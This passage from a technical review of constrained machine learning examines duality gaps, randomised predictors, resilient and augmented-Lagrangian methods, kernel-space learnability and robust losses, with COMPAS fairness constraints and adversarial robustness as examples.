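*Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization* (2026) trains a network to predict the dual variables. Without constraints on its training, the network's successive estimates fluctuated and did not reach the dual optimum.

### Where sampling helped

| What varies | Size of the set | Against a fixed uniform distribution | Against a gradient attack |
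|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes, all of Δ (DALE) | 3,072 dimensions | far better under attack | no test isolates the noise |
| Pixel changes, all but a fraction *q* | 3,072 dimensions | better on random perturbations only | far worse under attack |
| Image transformations | at most 420 choices | slightly better on CIFAR | no comparison |
| Points along the data | one weight per data point | better in two small experiments | no comparison |
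| Points in space and time | 2 to 4 dimensions | far better on some hard equations, worse on an easy one | no comparison |

Sampling helps most clearly with differential equations, where the set being sampled is small enough for a simple sampler to explore and the loss is concentrated in a small part of it. For pixel changes, DALE is effectively a gradient attack with very weak noise. None of these experiments shows that random sampling is better than a gradient attack at finding high losses.

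A program could find the worst image transformation without a sampler by trying every combination of operation and strength. There are at most 420 combinations, 140 times as many as the three that the sampler evaluates. Trying them all might not help, though. Hounie and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial transformations improved accuracy partly because an imperfect search limited the bias that the worst transformations introduce. A mild distribution may therefore be an advantage for augmentation, whereas a classifier under attack has to withstand the worst case.

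## 2023 to 2026: from the dual optimum to a classifier that meets the constraint

A small duality gap means that the dual problem has nearly the same optimal value as the original problem, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier returned by training meets the constraint.

The two classifiers from the 2021 proof show why. Classifier A has an objective loss of 0.1 and a constraint loss of 0.5, and classifier B has 0.5 and 0.1. The limit on the constraint loss is 0.3. At the optimal weight, ν = 1, both have a Lagrangian of 0.3, so training may return either. A exceeds the limit by 0.2, while B meets it but has an objective loss 0.2 above the dual value.

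The optimal weight doesn't determine whether to choose A or B, because the two tie at that weight. A is 0.2 above the constraint limit and B is 0.2 below it, so any weighted average of 0.2 and −0.2 is a supergradient, or possible slope, of the dual function there. The weight is optimal because zero is one of these supergradients, even though neither classifier has a constraint loss of exactly 0.3.

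Elenter and colleagues saw the same thing on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, with constraints on how much predictions change when gender or race changes. Accuracy settled about halfway through training. After that, all but one of the constraints were each violated in 30% to 45% of iterations. At least one was violated in 85% of iterations, so stopping at an arbitrary iteration would most likely have produced a classifier that broke a constraint.

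### Randomised predictors

Before 2020, researchers working on fairness constraints usually stored many classifiers and drew one at random for each prediction. Elenter and colleagues cite examples from 2018 and 2019 by Agarwal, Kearns and Cotter, each with colleagues. If a coin toss decides between A and B, the expected objective and constraint losses are both 0.3, as given by the dual. For a convex problem, averaging the successive solutions is enough, but averaging two networks' parameters generally produces a worse network.

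The mixture can be small, because Rahimi and colleagues show that every supergradient of the sampled dual is an average of the constraint losses of at most *m* + 1 minimisers, where *m* is the number of constraints. Two classifiers are therefore enough for one constraint, and 14 for the 13 constraints on COMPAS. Finding the right ones is difficult in practice, so the algorithms store a long sequence of classifiers instead. Random predictions could also give two people with identical records different answers, and Elenter and colleagues object that such predictions are harder to explain.

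The robust loss of a mixture of classifiers depends on whether the attacker knows which classifier was drawn. If the attacker knows, the loss is the average of the individual robust losses. If not, the attacker must choose one perturbation to use against all of them, so the loss is no higher than that average.

### A bound on the violation

Elenter and colleagues asked when a single minimiser is good enough. They start from the ideal problem over a convex class of functions. If the objective is strongly convex, with curvature at least $\mu_0$, the Lagrangian has only one minimiser at each weight, so ties like the one between A and B can't occur. The dual function then has a single slope at each point, and the minimiser at the optimal weight solves the constrained problem. A network that can closely approximate any function in the class should come close to this solution too.

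The closeness is easy to work out for one constraint. Suppose some network is within α of every function in the class, and the losses are *M*-Lipschitz. At a weight ν, the best network has a Lagrangian at most *M*α(1 + ν) above that of the ideal minimiser φ. Strong convexity means that a function at distance *d* from φ has a Lagrangian at least $\mu_0d^2/2$ higher. So

$$d\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2M\alpha(1+\nu)}{\mu_0}}$$

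and the constraint losses of the two differ by at most *Md*. This compares the network with φ at the network's own optimal weight. The optimal weight over functions is slightly different, and the rest of the proof bounds the effect of that difference. With *m* constraints, the full bound is

$$\max_i\big|C_i(f)-C_i(\phi^\star)\big|\ \le\ M\big[1+K(1+\bar\nu)\big]\sqrt{\frac{2mM\alpha(1+\bar\nu)}{\mu_0}}$$

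Here $C_i$ is the *i*-th constraint loss, *f* is any network that minimises the Lagrangian at the optimal weights, φ* is the ideal solution, and $\bar\nu$ is the larger of two sums of optimal weights, one for the problem over networks and one for the problem over functions. The condition number *K* grows when the losses curve sharply compared with $\mu_0$, or when two constraints are nearly redundant, with almost parallel gradients. Since φ* meets the limits, the right-hand side also bounds how far *f* can exceed them.

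Unlike the earlier theorems, this result covers every minimiser, but its bound on the violation is weak because it shrinks only with the square root of α. With *M*, *K*, $\mu_0$, *m* and $\bar\nu$ all equal to 1 and α = 0.01, the bound on the duality gap is 0.02 and the bound on the violation is 0.6. Reducing the second bound to 0.06 takes an α a hundred times smaller. The true violation can be much lower than the bound. If the Lagrangian is smooth and its derivative is zero at φ, it rises only with the square of the distance from φ, and the violation is then proportional to α. This happened in the 2020 example with a single number as the output, where α and the violation were both 0.05.

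Training also doesn't minimise the Lagrangian exactly. Elenter and colleagues extended the bound to the iterate with the highest dual value. This extension adds the error of the inner minimisation and a term proportional to the step size of ν under the square root. They left finite-sample error to future work.

Their test used a network with 64 hidden units and a limit of 0.001 on each change. The final network and a random mixture of earlier networks had similar accuracy and similar sensitivity to gender and race. To vary the model's richness, they projected the data onto fewer dimensions with a fixed random map. The constraint violation fell by up to a factor of ten as the number of dimensions grew. This agrees with the theorem, but projection also removes information from the inputs, so the problem changed along with the model.

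### Choosing the limit during training

A feasible classifier may not exist at all. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* puts a separate limit on the forecast error at each future time step, and *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) points out that nobody can easily tell in advance which limits are achievable, since this depends on the model, the unknown data distribution and the training algorithm. Hounie and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2023, called resilient constrained learning. As *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) describes it, each limit gets a slack *u* ≥ 0, and the objective gets a convex cost for using that slack:

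$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge0}\ \ell_0(\theta)+\frac b2\,u^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le\rho+u$$

Minimising the Lagrangian over *u* gives *u* = ν/*b*, so the slack is largest for the constraints that are hardest to meet. This subtracts ν²/(2*b*) from the dual function, which stops the weight from growing without limit.

Suppose the limit for A and B is 0.05, which neither meets. Without slack, the dual function and ν both keep growing. With *b* = 4, ν settles at 1 and the slack is 0.25, so the limit becomes 0.30. A and B tie again at ν = 1, so resilience gives a reasonable limit here but still doesn't determine which classifier to choose. In the accuracy-constrained robust problem, it would let someone specify the penalty for loosening ρ instead of ρ itself, but they would still have to choose *b*.

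### The augmented Lagrangian

The tie between A and B disappears if breaking the limit costs more than slack earns. The augmented Lagrangian does this by adding a squared penalty to the ordinary Lagrangian. For a constraint that must hold with equality, *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) writes it as the objective, plus the multiplier times the error in the constraint, plus a multiple of the squared error. For an inequality, let *v* be the constraint loss minus its limit. With a penalty parameter *a* > 0, the extra term is

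$$\begin{cases}\nu v+a v^2 & \text{if } v\ge-\nu/(2a)\\[2pt] -\nu^2/(4a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Once a constraint has enough slack, more slack earns nothing.

The multiplier and the penalty have different effects. In the one-variable problem of minimising $x^2$ subject to $x\ge1$, a penalty alone with *a* = 10 gives *x* = 0.91, and no finite penalty gives *x* = 1. With ν = 2, every *a* gives exactly 1. For A and B, the multiplier alone leaves a gap of 0.2. With ν = 0 and a penalty *a*, A has value 0.1 + 0.04*a* and B has value 0.5. They tie at *a* = 10, where the dual value is 0.5, the true optimum. For any larger *a*, B is the only minimiser.

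Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025) built a learning theory on this in *AL-CoLe*. They proved that the augmented dual has no gap if the objective is bounded below, the parameter set is closed, the losses are continuous in the parameters, and the parameters that nearly meet the constraints and nearly reach the optimum form a compact set. The case ν = 0 shows why. As *a* grows, the minimisers' violations must shrink to zero. By compactness, the minimisers have a limit point, which meets every constraint, so its objective can't be below the constrained optimum.

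The argument uses no convex class of functions and no atoms, and so α drops out. If the sampling error of every loss is at most ζ, the learned model exceeds each limit by at most ζ, and its objective loss is within

$$(2+\bar\nu)\,\zeta+m\,\bar a\,\zeta^2$$

of the best network's, where $\bar a$ is the larger of the optimal penalties for the sample and the true distribution. More data drives both terms to zero. Boero and colleagues therefore claim full PACC learnability, where the dual theorems of 2020 and 2021 left a residual.

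The bound grows with *a*, and *a* must be large when a much better classifier narrowly breaks the limit. With ζ = 0.02, the example needs *a* = 10 and the bound is 0.044. If A exceeded the limit by only 0.02 instead of 0.2, ruling it out would take *a* = 1,000, and the bound would be 0.44.

The conditions are also harder to meet for networks than they look. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number does not change the output. The set of near-optimal parameters is therefore unbounded, which violates the compactness condition unless the weights are capped. For a finite optimal ν and *a* to exist, Boero and colleagues also assume that the losses are twice differentiable in the parameters, that the gradients of the active constraints are independent, and that the Lagrangian curves strictly upwards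 in every direction that keeps those constraints active. ReLU networks aren't twice differentiable, and a network with more parameters than the data determine usually has flat directions.

The statement can also fail when two different networks are both optimal but their constraints have different multipliers, say 1 and 3. The dual value then reaches the optimum only with ν = 1 near the first network and only with ν = 3 near the second, so no finite pair of ν and *a* is optimal, even if every stated condition holds at both networks. The duality gap still closes in the limit as *a* grows.

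Boero and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS, again with limits on the change in predictions, and compared it with the ordinary dual method at the same settings. The dual variables moved more smoothly, especially for the constraints that were hardest to meet. The final network was slightly more accurate, and changing the recorded gender altered 1.5% of its predictions, compared with 7.6% before. A random mixture of the ordinary method's networks did about as well as the single augmented network. I think the result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test used one small dataset and a smaller step size for ν might also have smoothed the ordinary method's dual variables.

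### A large class for duality, a small one for learning

In an August 2026 preprint, Rahimi and colleagues kept the ordinary Lagrangian but changed the class of models to cover losses that aren't convex in the output, such as smoothed error rates. For these losses, a zero duality gap relies on Lyapunov's theorem and a decomposable class, which has to be very large.

Learning from a sample, by contrast, requires a class of limited richness. The usual measure of richness is Rademacher complexity, the average correlation that the best-fitting member of the class can achieve with random ±1 labels. If it goes to zero as the sample grows, sample averages are close to true averages for the whole class at once. A decomposable class fits random labels perfectly at every sample size, so its complexity does not go to zero.

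The theorems of 2020 and 2021 used one class of networks for both purposes, which weakened their guarantees by an amount that depends on the constant α. Rahimi and colleagues use a different class for each. The ideal problem is over a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which consists of weighted sums of bumps and their limits. With a Gaussian kernel, each bump has the form $e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/(2\sigma^2)}$, centered at a point $x'$. Every function in the space has a norm that measures its size and roughness, and a single bump of height *c* has norm |*c*|.

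The space isn't decomposable, because all its functions are smooth. But it is dense in a decomposable space: a smooth function can come as close as we like, on average over the data, to any function that switches abruptly. The Lagrangian is continuous in this sense of closeness, so its lowest value is the same over both spaces for every weight. The two dual functions are therefore identical, so the kernel problem also has zero gap, and the result doesn't involve α.

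The learner searches only a ball, the functions with norm at most $Q_n$, and lets the radius grow with the number *n* of samples. For a Gaussian kernel the Rademacher complexity of the ball is at most $Q_n/\sqrt n$. The standard choice in the paper is $Q_n=n^{1/4}$:

| Samples | Radius of the ball | Bound on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

The radius grows without limit, so the ball eventually contains any given function, while the complexity still goes to zero.

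The sample size needed depends on the Tikhonov complexity, the smallest norm that gets a function within ε of the Lagrangian's minimum. Rahimi and colleagues prove that this norm has a finite bound that doesn't depend on the sample size, so the sampled dual value converges to the true optimum of the constrained problem. If the norm grows no faster than a certain power of 1/ε, the sample size grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving the tolerance takes 16 times the data, compared with four times under the 2020 rate. The constants are large. For losses up to 1 and a model that meets the limits with a margin of 0.1, the bound on the weights is 40. At ε = 0.1 the main term is then (41/0.1)⁴, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ samples, before further constants.

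### No sample size that works for every distribution

PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every distribution. Rahimi and colleagues prove that this is impossible for their kernel space, even without constraints. A standard construction shows why. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into a million equal stripes and gives each a random label. A learner with 10,000 samples has seen at most 1% of the stripes and can only guess on the others, so its expected error rate is at least 49.5%, even though some smooth function in the kernel space labels almost every input correctly. The same argument works for any larger sample if there are enough stripes.

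They therefore adopt universal learnability, in which some sample size is enough for each fixed distribution, but no single size works for all of them. The learner does not need to know the distribution.

### The closure-realization gap

Even when the value converges, the returned function may still not meet the limits, for the same reason as with A and B. Rahimi and colleagues measure this obstacle with the closure-realization gap, which is defined at an optimal weight on the true distribution. Each supergradient at that weight is a list of constraint losses that the dual information allows. The gap is the largest distance from any of these lists to the closest constraint losses that a minimiser of the Lagrangian achieves.

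If A and B are the only minimisers in the kernel space, the supergradients correspond to constraint losses from 0.1 to 0.5. The worst case is 0.3, which differs from each classifier's constraint loss by 0.2, so the gap is 0.2. Over the decomposable space the gap is always zero, because some function that switches between A and B has a constraint loss of exactly 0.3.

The gap is also zero if the dual function is differentiable at the optimum. There is then a single supergradient, so every minimiser has the same constraint losses, and optimality implies that these losses meet the limits. The dual function is differentiable there if, at almost every input, only one output minimises the weighted sum of losses, as is the case when the losses are strictly convex.

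The main theorem states that, with high probability and given enough data, the returned function exceeds each limit by at most the gap plus any chosen tolerance. Its objective loss exceeds the optimum by at most the gap times the bound on the weights, plus the tolerance. If the gap is zero, both errors vanish as the data grow. Rahimi and colleagues also constructed an example on the interval from 0 to 1, with one constraint and a gap of 1/4, in which the learner can exceed the limit by exactly 1/4 no matter how much data it has.

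Part of that result comes from how the learner breaks ties. It returns the minimiser whose constraint loss is closest to the target, and two minimisers on opposite sides of the target can be equally close. With one constraint, it could always choose the one with the lower constraint loss. For A and B that would be B, which meets the limit, but its objective loss is 0.2 too high. With several constraints, there may be no feasible minimiser.

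The gap limits what one can recover from the dual, not what one can learn from data, so I think Rahimi and colleagues go too far in calling it a property of the problem and not of any algorithm. The kernel space contains smooth functions that nearly switch between A and B, with both losses close to 0.3. The dual learner misses them because they are not exact minimisers of the Lagrangian. A learner that minimised the sampled objective directly over the same growing balls, subject to the sampled limits with a little slack, would find functions at least that good, and its errors would go to zero whatever the gap is. This learner is hard to run, since it has to solve a non-convex constrained problem. The preprint notes that letting the radius grow faster could push the violation below the gap, because the ball would then contain near-switching functions sooner.

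### The recovery condition

The feasibility result also depends on the recovery condition, which the value result doesn't need. At every optimal weight, the true Lagrangian must attain its minimum in the kernel space, and as the sample grows, the sampled minimisers must come arbitrarily close to every true minimiser.

Ordinary classification can violate the first part. For example, the ramp loss falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the score for the correct label rises from −1 to 1, and is flat outside that range. The best score is at least 1 where one label is more likely and at most −1 where the other is. If these two regions touch, the best function jumps at their boundary. Functions in the Gaussian kernel space are continuous, so they can approach the minimum but never reach it.

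The second part can fail when there are ties. Random noise in the sample breaks a tie between A and B, but a small change in ν restores it. With a single constraint, ν is the only weight to adjust, and adjusting it generally can't restore a tie among three classifiers. At least one of the true minimisers would then have no sampled minimiser near it.

Rahimi and colleagues offer a condition for checking the assumption, but it requires a unique best output at almost every input, which already makes the gap zero. For a positive gap, they verified the assumption by hand in their one example and name a general criterion as the main open problem. They also show that if the gap is zero, the recovery condition nearly implies that the constrained problem has an exact solution in the kernel space. The proof that the learner finds a good feasible function therefore comes close to assuming that one exists.

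### Which objections reach the earlier theorems

The preprint criticises earlier dual guarantees on several grounds, and they don't all apply to the same results:

| Objection | Dual theorem of 2020 | Early 2021 | Proposition 4.4 on robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data can't remove the error from α | applies | applies | applies |
| The sample size depends on the distribution, through the weights | applies | applies | applies |
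| One class has to be both decomposable and small | no, the losses are convex | applies to non-convex losses | no, the loss is convex |
| The returned model may break a limit | applies | applies to some minimisers | applies to some minimisers |

The 2020 result on solving the sampled constrained problem directly avoids most of this, because its sample size doesn't depend on the distribution and it has no α. Rahimi and colleagues describe earlier PAC-type results in this field as distribution-dependent in general, which is true of the dual theorems but not of the 2020 result.

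They also object to the use of surrogate losses in constraints. A convex loss such as cross-entropy is a justified substitute for the error rate in the objective, but there is no similar guarantee that limiting the convex loss can replace limiting the error rate. This affects the accuracy-constrained robust problem, where ρ limits the cross-entropy. A classifier that is right on 95% of inputs with almost no loss, and wrong on the other 5% with a loss of 12, has an average loss of about 0.6. Setting ρ = 0.5 excludes this classifier, although its accuracy may be acceptable.

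### What carries over to robust losses

As stated, none of these results covers a robust loss. Elenter and colleagues, Boero and colleagues, and Rahimi and colleagues all define a loss as an average over data from a fixed distribution, computed from the model's output at each input. The kernel argument would need the most change to cover a robust loss, because it relies on switching between classifiers and on closeness on average, both of which fail for a robust loss in the early 2021 theorem.

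The augmented Lagrangian transfers more easily. If the loss is continuous in the parameters, so is its maximum over a closed and bounded Δ, and the proof that the gap closes therefore also applies to the accuracy-constrained problem. The proof that finite optimal weights exist doesn't apply, because it requires a twice-differentiable loss and the robust loss has kinks wherever the worst perturbation switches from one point of Δ to another.

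The strong-convexity argument is the most useful one to transfer. The robust loss *R* isn't strongly convex, because it stays the same when the output changes at a perturbation that no attacker would choose. But the constraint is on the nominal loss *C*, which enters the Lagrangian with weight ν. Suppose *C* is μ-strongly convex in the outputs on clean inputs, ν > 0 is the optimal weight over networks, and the other assumptions of Proposition 4.4 hold, with the closeness assumption holding for the whole convex hull. If φ minimises *R* + ν*C* over the hull and *f* minimises it over networks, then the value at *f* is at most *M*α(1 + ν) above the value at φ. The strong convexity of ν*C* then limits how far the outputs of *f* and φ can differ on clean inputs.

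It remains to bound the nominal loss of φ itself. If it were well above ρ, raising the weight would increase the dual function over the hull by a definite amount. That can't happen, because the dual function at ν is already within *M*α(1 + ν) of its maximum. Each of the two steps contributes the same error, and together they give

$$C(f)\ \le\ \rho+2M\sqrt{\frac{2M\alpha(1+\nu)}{\nu\mu}}$$

for every minimiser *f*, and not just for one of them as in Proposition 4.4. Lowering the weight instead of raising it shows that *C*(*f*) can't be far below ρ either, so the robust loss of *f* is also close to the best possible. The argument needs no smoothness of the robust loss, which is why it survives the kinks. It does need ν to be positive.

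With *M*, μ and ν equal to 1 and α = 0.0001, the violation is at most 0.04. The bound is much looser for cross-entropy. As a function of the probability of the correct class, cross-entropy has μ = 1, but if losses can reach 5, then *M* is 148, and keeping the violation below 0.1 would require an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. No one can guarantee an α that small for a real network, and a finite sample and imperfect training add further error. The bound explains why a rich enough network trained with a convex nominal loss should end up near its limit, but for a particular network it is far easier to keep a checkpoint whose held-out nominal loss meets ρ.
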